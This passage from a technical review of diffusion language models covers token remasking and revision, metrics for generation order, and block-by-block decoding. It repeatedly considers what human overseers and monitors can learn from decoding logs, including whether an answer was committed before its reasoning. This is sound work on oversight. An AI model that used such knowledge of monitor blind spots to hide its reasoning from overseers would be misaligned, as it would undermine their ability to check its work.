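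Remasking also did little for accuracy. With the usual blocks of 32 tokens, WINO raised the best scores by about half a percentage point on average. The gain was larger, about 3.2 points, when a learned policy with random choices unmasked the tokens. Frković and colleagues attribute the larger gain to low-quality tokens that the random choices had introduced.

### Learning which tokens to reopen

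Some developers train the model to find its own doubtful tokens. PRISM, the method Kim and colleagues built for this, gives each filled position a quality score:

$$g^i(y)=p(x^i=y^i \mid y \text{ with position } i \text{ masked}).$$

WINO estimates the same quantity, but here the network learns it directly. The researchers mask part of a real text, let the model fill some of the gaps, and train a small add-on to predict whether each new token matches the original. During generation, the sampler reopens the tokens that the add-on scores lowest.

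The scores can be very accurate where only one token is right. On a Sudoku board with three wrong digits, the trained model gave low scores to those three and scores of nearly 0.99 to the others. In LLaDA's solutions to HumanEval, PRISM corrected 19 of 26 syntax errors.

In ordinary prose, a low score is harder to interpret. In "I … to school", with the verb still missing, "school" may score poorly just because many other destinations would fit. The sampler also sets the number of reopenings independently of the scores, so it may reopen a good token that ranks last. And because each score concerns only one position, it can't fully capture an error in the overall reasoning.

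Even when remasking improves results, the sampler may not have picked the faulty tokens. With 1,024 steps, PRISM solved 42.7% of HumanEval problems, and ReMDM, which randomly chose which positions to remask, solved 42.5%. Without remasking, the score was 36.6%.

*Don't Settle Too Early* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RemeDi, which scores every position at every step, filled or masked. The sampler keeps only the top $K$ positions, and $K$ rises steadily until the block is complete. It masks a filled position again if that position drops out of the top $K$, either because its own score fell or because other positions overtook it. Readers need the whole block's scores from that step and the one before to tell which happened.

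Huang and colleagues trained these scores on texts with masks and random wrong tokens, then used reinforcement learning to reward good final answers. On MATH-500, the sampler reopened about 9 tokens per 32-token block for easy problems and 14 for hard ones. The standard deviations were between 7 and 12, so the count from a single block is a weak indicator of difficulty.

They also looked at what the revisions did to the text:

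- After an operator turned out to be "mod", the model changed the result from 0 to 5.
- It replaced "methyl group" with the more precise "secondary carbon".
- To insert "again" before "bounces", it reopened the tokens "b" and "ounces" and wrote them again further along.
- It split the token "Mish" into "M" and "ish" to use up a spare position.

The last revision appears in the log but doesn't change a single letter of the visible text.

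*ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy of about 300,000 parameters to fill, keep or reopen positions while the language model stays fixed. The policy receives a reward only for correct final answers, so it may learn to reopen a token because doing so tended to help in similar situations, even if the token was fine.

### Overwriting a token directly

LLaDA2.1 (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) can replace a token without masking it first. Its sampler uses two thresholds. It fills a mask if the network's top token there has a probability above $\tau_{\text{mask}}$, and it overwrites an existing token if the top token there is different and has a probability above $\tau_{\text{edit}}$. The log entry for an edit contains the old token, the new token and the new token's probability. A log that recorded only which positions were masked would not show the edit.

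Editing also lets operators lower the confidence required to first commit a token. In what the developers call Speedy Mode, the sampler commits less certain tokens as a draft and relies on later edits to fix them. The 100-billion-parameter version wrote 5.93 tokens per pass in Speedy Mode and 3.64 in Quality Mode, with average benchmark scores of 72.3 and 73.5, respectively.

An optional feature lets the model go back and edit blocks it has already finished. It raised the large model's average score on ten benchmarks from 70.7 to 72.7. When the feature is on, the log has to keep recording changes to a block after the sampler has moved on to the next.

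### How DiffusionGemma changes its tokens

DiffusionGemma has no separate rule for revision. Because its sampler sorts the positions and draws new tokens at every step, a committed token can change in two ways. If its position falls outside the new set of accepted positions, the sampler overwrites it with a random token. If its position stays in the set, the new draw may still produce a different token. The canvases and accepted positions together are enough to distinguish the two cases.

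A token can be replaced or renoised without the network losing confidence in it. If the network gives a token 98% probability, a draw will pick something else one time in fifty. A position can also be renoised because others became more certain, since the most certain positions count toward the 0.1-nat cap first. Suppose a position has an entropy of 0.02 nats, and the more certain positions add up to 0.06. Five neighbours then drop from 0.5 to 0.01 each. The total for the more certain positions rises to 0.11, so the sampler renoises the position even though the network's prediction there hasn't changed. The token may well return a step later, since the self-conditioning vectors still carry the prediction.

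### What happens without revision

Pynadath, Perez-Nieves and colleagues (2026), in *RES*, tested how much these revisions matter by running DiffusionGemma with and without them on two coding benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In the runs without revisions, they froze each token as soon as the sampler accepted it. They then raised the entropy bound step by step, so that the sampler accepted more tokens at once.

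As the bound rose, average accuracy fell from 73% to about 20% with frozen tokens but stayed near 70% with normal revision. The pattern was much the same when the researchers repeated both conditions without renoising, leaving rejected positions as they were. DiffusionGemma can evidently correct its accepted tokens without returning them to noise first.

At the default bound of 0.1, about 97% to 99% of accepted positions never changed, so roughly three to eight positions changed on a full canvas of 256 tokens. A log of first acceptances would match nearly all of the final text, though the answer itself could be among the exceptions. Changes were much more common at looser bounds, and the collapse of the frozen runs suggests that many first acceptances should not have been kept. A log of first acceptances would then be a poor record of the final text.

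The simulation doesn't show what the revisions corrected. A looser bound leads to more mismatches like "New Angeles", and repairing those could account for much of the difference even if the model never changed the substance of its answer.

Pynadath and colleagues use these results to design a sampler that freezes tokens gradually. Once enough consecutive tokens at the left edge of the canvas are acceptable, the sampler makes them permanent and adds fresh noise on the right. Accepted tokens further right can still change. In a log from this sampler, how long a token had to change therefore depends partly on its position.

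### One log entry, four causes

Different events can leave the same entry in a log. In each case of the invented example below, the entry shows position 5 changing from "safe" to "now". The probabilities are what the network would give "safe" if that token were hidden from it, first at commitment and then just before withdrawal.

| Cause | Draft before | Draft after | Probability of "safe" | Sampler flag |
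|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reopening | The old bridge is **safe** (blank) | The old bridge is **now** (blank) | 0.50, then 0.50 | Random |
| Clash with a neighbour | The old bridge is **safe** safe | The old bridge is **now** safe | 0.90, then 0.02 | Low confidence |
| Shift by one position | The old bridge is **safe** now | The bridge is safe **now** | 0.90, then 0.03 | Low confidence |
| Change of substance | The old bridge is **safe** | The old bridge is **now** closed | 0.90, then 0.03 | Low confidence |

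In the first row, the network gave both words about the same probability, and the sampler happened to reopen the position. The unchanged probability and the flag are enough to identify this case. An outside program that rewrites tokens, such as a safety filter, would need its own flag.

The other three rows look alike in both fields. To recognise the shift, a reader has to align the two drafts, as a file-comparison tool would, and see that the only real change was the loss of "old". Telling the clash from the change of substance requires reading the whole canvas. In the second row, the sampler had committed "safe" twice in the same step and then repaired the duplicate. In the last row, suppose a later sentence had come to mention a cracked support. Here too, confidence dropped after other tokens changed, but the answer to the user's question also changed. As with the factors of 51, only a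 rerun without the sentence about the support could confirm that it caused the change.

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to count the square numbers in a range. At step 3, its predictions were split about equally between a one-digit and a two-digit answer. By the next step it had settled on one digit, and all the text after the answer moved one position earlier. Counting every changed position as a revision could make this single decision about the length of a number look like dozens of revisions.

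Having to shift the text may also prevent a revision. The same researchers saw DiffusionGemma get stuck on an early answer before its reasoning was complete, often where a correction would have moved everything after it. A token can therefore stay unchanged even when the finished reasoning doesn't support it.

### Two readings of frequent revision

If a model revises often, its early commitments are poor evidence of intent. A sampler with a low confidence threshold commits tokens that the network rates only slightly more probable than the alternatives, and some of them will be chosen by chance. An alarming word that appears in step 2 and disappears by step 4 may never have had a high probability. An overseer who treated every such word as evidence of a plan would raise many false alarms.

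The same revisions can also be the most valuable part of the log. They record wording that the model used for a while and then dropped, such as the digit in DiffusionGemma's number puzzle, and autoregressive models leave no such record.

For a given system, experiments could decide between these readings:

1. Restore the canvas from just before the withdrawn token first appeared, and rerun the generation with different random seeds. If the token comes back in most runs, it reflects the network's predictions at that stage. If it rarely does, it was probably a chance draw.
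2. Put a different token in its place and let the run finish. If the rest of the text changes more than it does between ordinary reruns, the withdrawn token had an influence.
3. Give one monitor the drafts and another only the final text, in cases where the experimenters already know what the model did. The rejected drafts are useful to overseers if the first monitor does better.

How often committed tokens change, and what those changes show, may differ between settings of the same model. At its default bound, DiffusionGemma changes so few accepted tokens that early commitments are mostly reliable and there are few rejected drafts to read. A looser bound produces more rejected drafts, but probably also more that reflect only clashes between tokens drawn in the same step. When WINO reopens a token in LLaDA or Dream, the network usually restores the same token, so even many reopenings add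 little rejected wording.

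## What order do current models follow, and how is it measured?

Researchers who describe a diffusion model as writing "mostly left to right" usually rely on the correlation between a token's place in the text and the step at which the sampler committed it. Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found values above 0.8 on several kinds of task for LLaDA2-flash, a 100-billion-parameter model from Ant Group. Asaria and colleagues found values around 0.5 for DiffusionGemma. The two teams measured different things, so the gap may not be due to the models alone.

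### Kendall's τ and finalization parallelism

The correlation is Kendall's τ, which works on pairs of tokens. If the sampler committed the left token of a pair at an earlier step than the right one, the pair is concordant. If the right token came first, the pair is discordant, and if both came in the same step, the pair is tied. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs in a text of $n$ tokens,

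$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Writing one token at a time from left to right gives 1, and writing from right to left gives −1. A value near 0 means that a token's position does not predict when the sampler committed it.

Diffusion models commit many tokens at once, so ties are common. A corrected version, $\tau_b$, makes some allowance for them. With $n_0$ for the total number of pairs and $T$ for the number of tied ones,

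$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{n_0\,(n_0-T)}}.$$

To measure how many tokens a model writes at once, Zhong and colleagues introduced average finalization parallelism (AFP), the number of tokens divided by the number of steps in which at least one token became final. An autoregressive model has an AFP of 1, and a model that wrote 100 tokens in a single step would have an AFP of 100.

Here is an invented six-token run:

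| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Water | boils | at | 100 | degrees | Celsius |
| Step | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Six tokens make 15 pairs. Three are tied: "Water" with "boils", "at" with "degrees", and "100" with "Celsius". One is discordant, because "degrees" came before "100", and the other 11 are concordant. So τ is (11 − 1)/15, or 0.67, and $\tau_b$ is 10/√(15 × 12), or 0.75. The run took three steps, so its AFP is 2.

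If the sampler had instead committed the first three words in step 1 and the last three in step 2, no pair would be out of order but six would be tied, giving a τ of 0.60 and a $\tau_b$ of 0.77. This run scores as less ordered than the first on τ but slightly more ordered on $\tau_b$. When a share $f$ of the pairs is tied and the rest are all in order, τ equals $1-f$ and $\tau_b$ equals $\sqrt{1-f}$, so even the corrected measure can't reach 1 unless the model writes one token per step.

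### Why confidence tends to move rightwards

*Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* attributes the left-to-right lean to the prompt's position. A network's predictions are sharpest next to known text, and at the start the only known text is the prompt, on the left. The leftmost open position therefore tends to have the highest probability. Once the sampler fills it, the next position has known text beside it and tends to rank highest in turn. In a test with LLaDA on four sets of 100 questions, the average probability of the most likely token fell steeply over the first 15 positions of a fully masked response.

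It rose again near the end of the canvas, where the network predicted end-of-text markers. Committing one marker makes another just before it more likely, so the sampler sometimes fills the canvas from the end backward.

Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, measured the same effect more directly in four masked diffusion models of up to 8 billion parameters. They made each model write strictly from left to right and logged when each position first reached a probability of 0.9. Between 60% and 64% of positions reached that level only when they were within seven places of the leftmost gap, which the paper calls the frontier. Between 15% and 24% reached it only when they were the leftmost gap themselves.

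A confidence rule would therefore produce a left-to-right tendency whether or not the model needs earlier text to work out later text.

The order also depends on the sampler's settings. In *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Dream on one maths problem, committing the lowest-entropy position at each step. At the default temperature of 0.1, with unlikely tokens cut off, Dream wrote roughly from left to right. At a temperature of zero with no cut-off, end markers had the lowest entropy, so the canvas filled from right to left, leaving only three tokens for the answer. Both runs used the same weights, though the comparison covers only a single prompt.

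### LLaDA2-flash

Zhong and colleagues tested eight masked diffusion models on 58 benchmarks covering knowledge, maths, reasoning, language understanding, coding and agentic tasks such as calling software tools. They compared accuracy across all eight but analysed the order of writing mainly in LLaDA2-flash, which decodes text block by block. They calculated τ separately within each block.

τ was above 0.8 on maths, reasoning and code, and lower on agentic and language-understanding tasks. The researchers attributed the lower values to the model drawing on the whole text instead of deriving each part from the one before.

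The last block of an answer was less ordered than the others in every domain. According to Zhong and colleagues, the model places the end marker first and then fills in the text before it. Like DiffusionGemma's early padding, the marker shows roughly how long the answer will be.

τ also showed sharp local drops at transitions, such as the move from working to final answer or from code to a comment. In one example, about three footballers who swap positions several times, τ is lowest around the last swap, shortly before the model writes "Wait" and starts to check its work. The paper suggests that the model is planning or checking at such points. But headings, line breaks and linking phrases also cluster at transitions and are easy to predict, so a confidence rule would commit them early and produce the same drop in τ without any planning.

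The researchers also report that the model builds a "structural backbone" before adding detail. They sorted words by part of speech and averaged the "local step" of each kind. The averages were 3.3 for numbers, 3.6 for names, 4.6 for punctuation, 4.8 for nouns, 5.4 for adverbs, 5.6 for verbs and 6.3 for adjectives. Verbs coming after adverbs doesn't quite fit the pattern. A bigger problem is that the table's caption defines the local step as the token's position inside the block. If that is what they averaged, the figures show where in a block each kind of word tends to appear, not when the model wrote it. The smaller study of LLaDA on Wikipedia text also found that numbers settled first, but there punctuation settled last.

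The tokens that LLaDA2-flash finalized in parallel were mostly line breaks, punctuation, JSON delimiters and stock phrases. Correct answers had a higher AFP than incorrect ones. In knowledge and maths tasks, AFP also rose from block to block in correct answers but stayed flat in incorrect ones. This may be because later steps become easier to predict once the earlier ones are correct.

A high AFP isn't always a good sign, though. When the model got stuck repeating itself, its AFP was five to seven times the normal level and τ was near zero. The low τ is at least partly due to ties between tokens filled in the same step. If a model fills a 32-token block in two steps of 16, τ without a correction for ties can't exceed 0.52, even if the steps are in perfect order. If it fills the block in one step, all the pairs are tied and τ is zero. Zhong and colleagues introduced the two measures to separate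 order from parallelism, but uncorrected τ still falls as parallelism rises.

Sudoku is the clearest case where left-to-right order would be a poor choice, because a cell on the right may have only one possible digit while a cell on the left has several. Zhong and colleagues write that diffusion models fill in the easier cells first, but their tables report scores rather than the order in which cells were filled. After training on 50 puzzles, Dream 7B solved 80 of 100 new ones, while the autoregressive Qwen3-8B solved 55 after five times as many passes through the training set. These scores are consistent with the claim about order but don't demonstrate it. The claim is still plausible, because a good network should be most confident about a cell with only one possible digit.

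### DiffusionGemma

Asaria and colleagues used their hook in DiffusionGemma's sampler to record the first call that accepted a token at each position and the entropy at that moment. They ran 20 prompts for each of six kinds of task, with five random seeds per prompt, for a total of 600 generations. The full study took about 0.9 hours on one H100 graphics processor, so repeating it is practical for anyone who can run the model.

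The table gives their results. "Control" is the $\tau_b$ of an artificial run that commits blocks of 16 tokens in strict order, with all the tokens in a block tied. The last two columns are estimated from the $\tau_b$ and the share of tied pairs, as if each task's averages described a single run.

| Task | $\tau_b$ | Control | Tokens per acceptance | Pairs tied | Pairs in order | Pairs out of order |
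|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 0.96 | 25.5 | 28% | 58% | 14% |
| Code (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 0.94 | 23.0 | 49% | 41% | 10% |
| Code (MBPP) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 19.8 | 19% | 68% | 13% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 0.41 | 5.8 | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 0.96 | 12.6 | 11% | 68% | 21% |
| JSON | −0.04 | 0.75 | 8.5 | 72% | 13% | 15% |

The estimates span almost the same range as the paper's figures, which put between 8.6% and 20.8% of pairs out of order. The paper adds that its out-of-order pairs include ties, but that can't be right, because ties alone make up 72% of the pairs in JSON.

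Similar values of $\tau_b$ can come from quite different runs. Maths and open-ended instructions score about the same, but the open-ended answers have about 50% more out-of-order pairs and far fewer ties. JSON scores about zero mainly because the sampler accepts most of the text at the same time. Only about 28% of its pairs have any order, and those are split almost evenly between the two directions.

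On the four tasks with longer answers, DiffusionGemma scores well below the control. Asaria and colleagues conclude that it doesn't simply write one block after another, though they warn that much of the apparent disorder comes from ties. The share due to ties varies by task. In maths, ties alone would lower a perfectly ordered run's score to √0.72, or 0.85, so most of the drop to 0.51 comes from tokens that were out of order. In HumanEval, ties alone would lower the score to 0.71, which accounts for about half of the drop.

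The control is not a useful baseline for short answers. A 20-token answer fits into two blocks of 16, so most of its token pairs are tied and even this strictly ordered run scores poorly. DiffusionGemma scores higher than the control on factual questions, but this doesn't show how sequential the model is.

Makarov and colleagues measured DiffusionGemma's order differently, by the share of tokens first accepted while a position further left was still open. In the six-token example, the share is one in six because only "degrees" qualifies. In DiffusionGemma it was between 57% and 79%, and the sampler later revised these tokens 1.3 to 6.2 times as often as those accepted at the frontier.

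A model can lean towards left-to-right writing while accepting most of its tokens ahead of a gap, because a single position left unfilled puts every token accepted to its right ahead of a gap. Suppose a sampler writes a 100-token text in order, except that it leaves the first position until last. The other 99 tokens all count as ahead of the gap, yet τ is 0.96, since only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are out of order.

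### How the measurements can mislead

The largest error comes from padding. When Asaria and colleagues included the end markers that fill the unused part of the canvas, $\tau_b$ was about −0.9, as if DiffusionGemma wrote from right to left. The sampler accepts padding early, and padding is always on the right, so every pair of a word and an end marker counts as out of order. Adding six end markers to the sentence about water, all committed one step before the first word, changes its $\tau_b$ from 0.75 to −0.46, even though the words are committed in the same order as before.

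If the sampler accepts all the padding in one early step, $\tau_b$ can't fall below about −0.71 unless it also accepts the words from right to left. A value near −0.9 therefore suggests that the sampler accepted the padding over several steps, starting from the end of the sequence, as *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* describes for masked models. Asaria and colleagues' main results all exclude padding.

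Grouping tokens into bins can make a model look more sequential than it is. The researchers first ran a smaller study with two seeds and 16-token bins, and concluded that DiffusionGemma wrote 16-token blocks in order. They then tried several bin sizes on the maths answers:

| Tokens per bin | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_b$ between bins | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

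If the model worked in blocks of 16, the value should jump at that size. Instead it rises steadily, because larger bins hide more of the disorder inside them. The method also gives each bin the time of its earliest token, so a bin can count as early when nearly all of it is still noise. Since a 256-token canvas has only four bins of 64, the value of 0.91 is based on at most six pairs per canvas. The researchers withdrew their first conclusion.

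Withdrawn commitments are also a problem because the hook recorded only the first acceptance at each position. Across the 600 generations, the sampler withdrew an accepted position 4,524 times, while 220 generations had no withdrawals. The mean was 7.5 withdrawals per generation but the median was 2, so a minority of generations accounts for most withdrawals.

To see whether this affected the order, Asaria and colleagues recalculated $\tau_b$ using only runs without withdrawals. It rose from 0.51 to 0.58 in maths, fell from 0.43 to 0.39 on HumanEval, and barely changed for factual answers and JSON. The overall pattern holds, although runs without withdrawals may also be easier. Recording the last acceptance as well as the first would test this on all 600 runs with little extra storage.

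Finally, results from different tasks shouldn't be pooled. Asaria and colleagues used the AUROC to test whether the model's confidence predicted correct answers. The AUROC is the chance that a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.75 for maths and 0.47 for factual questions, but 0.44 when they pooled the tasks, lower than either. Tasks differ in their typical entropy and in how often the model gets them right, so a pooled score partly compares the tasks with each other.

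The mean τ over tasks is not a useful summary. For DiffusionGemma it is 0.41, which is lower than five of the six task values and far above the sixth.

### Comparing the two studies

The difference between 0.8 and 0.5 does not measure how much more sequential LLaDA2-flash is, because the two studies compared different sets of tokens. Zhong and colleagues calculated τ within blocks, so they compared only nearby tokens, while Asaria and colleagues compared tokens across a whole canvas of up to 256 positions. If LLaDA2-flash writes 256 tokens in blocks of 32, the order of the blocks fixes the order of 88% of the pairs, and the within-block τ leaves out all of these.

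The formulas also differ, since Zhong and colleagues used plain $\tau$ and Asaria and colleagues used $\tau_b$. Converting DiffusionGemma's maths result to plain $\tau$ lowers it from 0.51 to about 0.43, which widens the gap. One study also timed tokens by when they became final, and the other by when the sampler first accepted them.

Batch size may affect τ the most. DiffusionGemma accepted an average of 25.5 tokens at a time in maths. Zhong and colleagues report an AFP of 3.3 for LLaDA2-mini, a smaller relative of LLaDA2-flash. If a model filled a 32-token block with 25 tokens in one step and seven in the next, its plain τ could be no higher than 0.35, even if it worked from left to right. Only a model that writes in small batches can have a value above 0.8.

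Comparing the two models properly would require running both on the same prompts and calculating the same measure over the same stretch of text, preferably also reporting the shares of tied and out-of-order pairs.

Other model types need another definition of commitment. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) studies Sigma, which refines continuous vectors, so its sampler never accepts a token at a particular step. The paper counts a position as committed from the step after which its top prediction always matches the final token and has a probability of at least 0.9. It finds less left-to-right bias within a block than in masked models that commit by confidence. But under this definition, a word that the network predicts correctly from step 10 may not count as committed until step 200 if its probability stays below 0.9 until then. In a masked model, the sampler might have accepted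 the same word at step 10.

### What an overseer can infer from "mostly left to right"

If a model writes mostly from left to right, an early token was probably already in place when the network predicted one much further on in the text. Earlier text could therefore probably have influenced later text in most cases, though the order alone doesn't show that it did. This inference is weakest for neighbouring tokens, because the sampler often accepts them together.

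A high τ also can't rule out the most important exception, an answer committed before its working. Suppose the last token of a 100-token response is the result of a calculation. If the sampler commits that token first and the other 99 in order, τ is still 0.96, and only 1% of the tokens count as ahead of the gap. In a real example from He and colleagues, a model committed a total of $1330 before finishing the working. When the sampler delayed the answer, the model got the correct total of $1430.

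In plain masked diffusion, a single output whose answer was committed before its working gives an overseer firmer information than any average over many outputs. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) points out that once an answer token is visible and can't be masked again, everything the model generates afterward is conditioned on that answer. The working in such an output was therefore written after the answer, regardless of the order in which they appear in the final text. Even so, the network might have computed the answer properly in a single pass before it wrote any working. In DiffusionGemma, the sampler can also change the answer later.

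A low τ is normal for JSON, and for Sudoku it may reflect a sensible method, so it isn't suspicious by itself. Comparing τ with its value in earlier runs of the same model, on the same task and with the same settings, could still be useful. For instance, a maths answer with a τ near zero and an unusually high AFP may be stuck in a loop.

Makarov and colleagues trace individual commitments rather than averaging over whole runs, because averages mix harmful commitments with harmless ones. An overseer who wants to know whether a model settled on its answer before the working should likewise look up the steps at which it committed the tokens of each.

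## How much of a sequential record does block-by-block decoding restore?

Most large diffusion models write long answers in blocks, finishing one before they start the next. A finished block gives an overseer text that was complete before any later text existed, which commitment order within a canvas can't provide. How much this helps depends on the length of the blocks and on whether the sampler keeps them separate.

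### Diffusion within blocks, left to right between them

Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, combined the two ways of writing. They split a text into $B$ blocks of equal length and write its probability as

$$\log p(x)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log p(x^{b}\mid x^{<b}),$$

where $x^b$ is block number $b$ and $x^{<b}$ is everything before it. This is the formula for an autoregressive model with blocks in place of single tokens. A diffusion model supplies each term of the sum, so the tokens inside a block can settle in any order. If every block holds one token, the model is autoregressive. If one block covers the whole text, it is a plain diffusion model.

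A block diffusion model enforces the order of blocks through attention, the mechanism by which a network uses other positions when it computes its prediction for one of them. Each position can use information from its own block and earlier blocks, but not from later ones. In training, the network likewise learns to restore a noisy block using the clean text before it.

Arriola and colleagues chose this design for practical reasons. The model can keep adding blocks, so its answers have no fixed length. It can also store its internal results for finished text in a key-value (KV) cache and reuse them. A full-canvas model can't reuse its results exactly, because the results for each token depend on all the other tokens and have to be recomputed at each step.

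### Blocks imposed by the sampler

The original LLaDA also writes in blocks, although its network wasn't trained to. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes a network in which every position can attend to every other. The canvas covers the whole answer from the start, and the sampler divides it into blocks and fills them from left to right. As *Self Speculative Decoding for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the sampler can't accept a token in a later block until the current block is complete, however high the network's confidence in that token.

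In both kinds of model, a finished block is normally final. But in LLaDA the imposed boundary only limits which tokens the sampler accepts, and the network still makes predictions for later blocks on every pass. Someone who logged the probabilities might find that a particular answer in the last block was already the most probable while the sampler was still filling the first. Because attention runs in both directions, the network's computations at those masked positions can also affect its predictions for the current block within the same pass.

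LLaDA's block size is a setting that operators can change without retraining, and *AdaBlock-dLLM* (2025) adapts block size to the meaning of the text during generation. Adaptive sizing could bring the block boundaries closer to the steps of an argument, but the log would then have to store where each block ended.

Training on blocks seems to improve text quality. Arriola and colleagues had small models generate passages of 2,048 tokens and used GPT-2 Large, an older autoregressive model, to measure how unpredictable the text was (lower is better). A full-canvas model with imposed blocks scored 41.3, while models trained on blocks of 16 scored 31.5. The trained models also had an improved noise schedule, so the blocks may not account for the whole difference.

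LLaDA2.1 belongs to the trained kind. According to *Targeted Remasking* (2026), it typically uses blocks of 32 tokens, attends only to current and earlier blocks, and freezes each block once finished. However, an optional feature lets it edit finished blocks. With that feature on, a block boundary shows only that the text before it was complete at that point, since the model may have rewritten it later.

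### What DiffusionGemma fixes at a boundary

DiffusionGemma trained on blocks of 256 tokens. When it finishes a canvas, three things happen, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*:

1. The sampler stops and returns the finished text.
2. The network reads the finished tokens once more, this time with each token attending only to the text on its left, and adds the results to the cache.
3. The sampler fills a new canvas with random tokens and starts again, with the self-conditioning vectors set to zero.

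From then on, the old canvas is "permanently frozen". Its cache entries don't change either, because finished text never attends to later text.

Only the finished tokens pass from one canvas to the next. The cache entries are not readable, but the network computes them from the text alone, as an autoregressive model does. The rejected drafts, confidences and self-conditioning vectors are not carried over. A word that the model considered and dropped in one canvas can therefore affect the next only through its effect on the finished text.

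This makes boundaries convenient places to run experiments. An investigator can restart DiffusionGemma from a boundary with only the text so far, while restarting from the middle of a canvas also requires the draft tokens, the self-conditioning vectors and the step number. A monitor can also read a finished canvas and stop the model before it begins the next.

### How many checkpoints an answer has

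For an answer of 1,024 tokens, the table shows how many times part of the text becomes final, counting the end of the answer, and how often a block boundary separates two tokens.

| Tokens per block | Fixed checkpoints | Share of all token pairs separated | Share of pairs 20 tokens apart separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 75% | 6% |
| 32 | 32 | 97% | 62% |
| 4 | 256 | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1 (autoregressive) | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

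The third column makes large blocks look better than they are. With blocks of 256 tokens, boundaries separate three quarters of all pairs, but the tokens in most of those pairs are far apart. Boundaries separate only 6% of pairs that are 20 tokens apart, which is roughly the length of a sentence.

If a boundary separates two tokens, the later one can't have influenced the earlier one. Suppose the answer contains a calculation at token 300, an intermediate result at token 420, a check of that result at token 500, and a conclusion at token 900. An overseer might ask:

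- Did the conclusion influence the calculation? Blocks of any size in the table rule this out.
- Did the model adjust the result at token 420 to agree with the check at token 500? Blocks of 32 rule this out. Blocks of 256 don't, because both tokens are in the second block.
- Did a unit at token 505 influence the number at token 501? Only blocks of 4 and autoregressive decoding rule this out.

Like commitment order, a block boundary does not show whether the earlier text influenced the later text. A diffusion model, like an autoregressive one, can write out its reasoning after it has already settled on an answer internally.

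Many answers are too short to contain a useful block boundary. With its thinking mode off, DiffusionGemma averaged 239 tokens per answer on the instruction-following test IFEval and 298 on GSM8K maths problems, or about one canvas per answer.

In one example from the technical report, Google DeepMind's team asked for the value of $7\times(\sqrt{111+10}-3)-9^2$, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. Gemma 4, writing from left to right, began with −1, worked out −25, and added a correction. DiffusionGemma's top prediction for the answer also started at −1, then changed to −15 and finally to −25, and the canvas was finished after five steps. DiffusionGemma's final text is the better answer, but its wrong first guess appears only in its drafts, whereas Gemma 4's mistake remains in its output. Block-by-block decoding doesn't preserve DiffusionGemma's revisions in the final text here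 because they all happen within one canvas, before the block boundary at token 256.

### Why block sizes differ

Block diffusion models predict text more accurately with smaller blocks. Arriola and colleagues compared 110-million-parameter models on web text by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The autoregressive model scored 17.5. Block diffusion scored 20.7 with blocks of 4, 21.7 with blocks of 8 and 22.3 with blocks of 16, and a full-canvas model scored 23.0. The diffusion figures are upper limits that become looser as blocks grow, so part of the increase may come from the measure. But the GPT-2 scores don't have this problem, and they also worsened as blocks grew, from 23.6 with blocks of 4 to 31.5 with blocks of 16.

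Among larger models, Zhong and colleagues found that the diffusion models closest to autoregressive ones in accuracy tend to use small blocks. OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion is most accurate with blocks of four tokens and only one new token per step. It then needs as many denoising steps as an autoregressive model would, and the only remaining feature of diffusion is that it can fill the four positions in each block in any order.

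Zhong and colleagues attribute the pattern to the dependence between tokens, which a sampler ignores when it draws several at once. They expect this dependence to grow with block size. But block size only limits how many tokens the sampler can draw together, so a sampler that filled a block of 256 one token at a time would avoid the problem. The models compared also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of block size.

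Small blocks also make better use of the cache, because the model can store a block only once it is complete. In DiffusionGemma, Pynadath and colleagues measured the unbroken run of positions at the left edge of the canvas that already held their final tokens. By step 20, this run covered more than half of the canvas on average, and the network was still recomputing all of it on every pass.

Larger blocks can speed up decoding, since a model can't write more tokens per pass than a block holds. On an H100 graphics processor, one DiffusionGemma pass over 256 positions takes only 3.2 times as long as a single-token pass of Gemma 4. But when Shen and colleagues increased DiffusionGemma's block size from 256 to 512 on a newer processor, overall speed fell by 41%. Each pass took 1.84 times as long, while the number of tokens per pass rose only from 15.6 to 16.7. The model had trained on canvases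 of 256, which may be one reason tokens per pass rose so little.

For now, speed gives Google little reason to run this model with larger canvases. But hardware and training methods change, and Engels and colleagues warn that a single canvas may in future be big enough to hold complex reasoning.

### Rolling windows

Some developers loosen the boundaries between blocks instead of changing the block size. *Set Diffusion* (2026) argues that rigid blocks limit speed and flexibility because decoding each block can't start until the previous one is finished.

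Rolling Entropy Sampling, from Pynadath and colleagues, turns the canvas into a sliding window and freezes tokens gradually from the left. In the main experiments, the sampler froze a run of accepted tokens and added it to the cache only once the run was at least 32 tokens long. The rest of the window keeps its progress.

Across seven benchmarks, this increased tokens per pass from 19.3 to 25.5 and reduced average accuracy from 80.7% to 78.8%. Most of the loss came from IFEval, where accuracy fell from 93.1% to 82.4%. Pynadath and colleagues suspect that the window's noise, light on the left and heavy on the right, differs too much from the noise in training, but they haven't tested this.

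A 1,024-token answer could now have up to about 32 checkpoints instead of 4, at positions that vary from run to run. An overseer learns less from each one, though. At an ordinary block boundary, the text to the right doesn't exist yet. When the rolling sampler freezes a run of 32 tokens, the window may already hold drafts of the next 224. The network had those drafts as input while it was settling the 32, so they may have influenced the frozen text.

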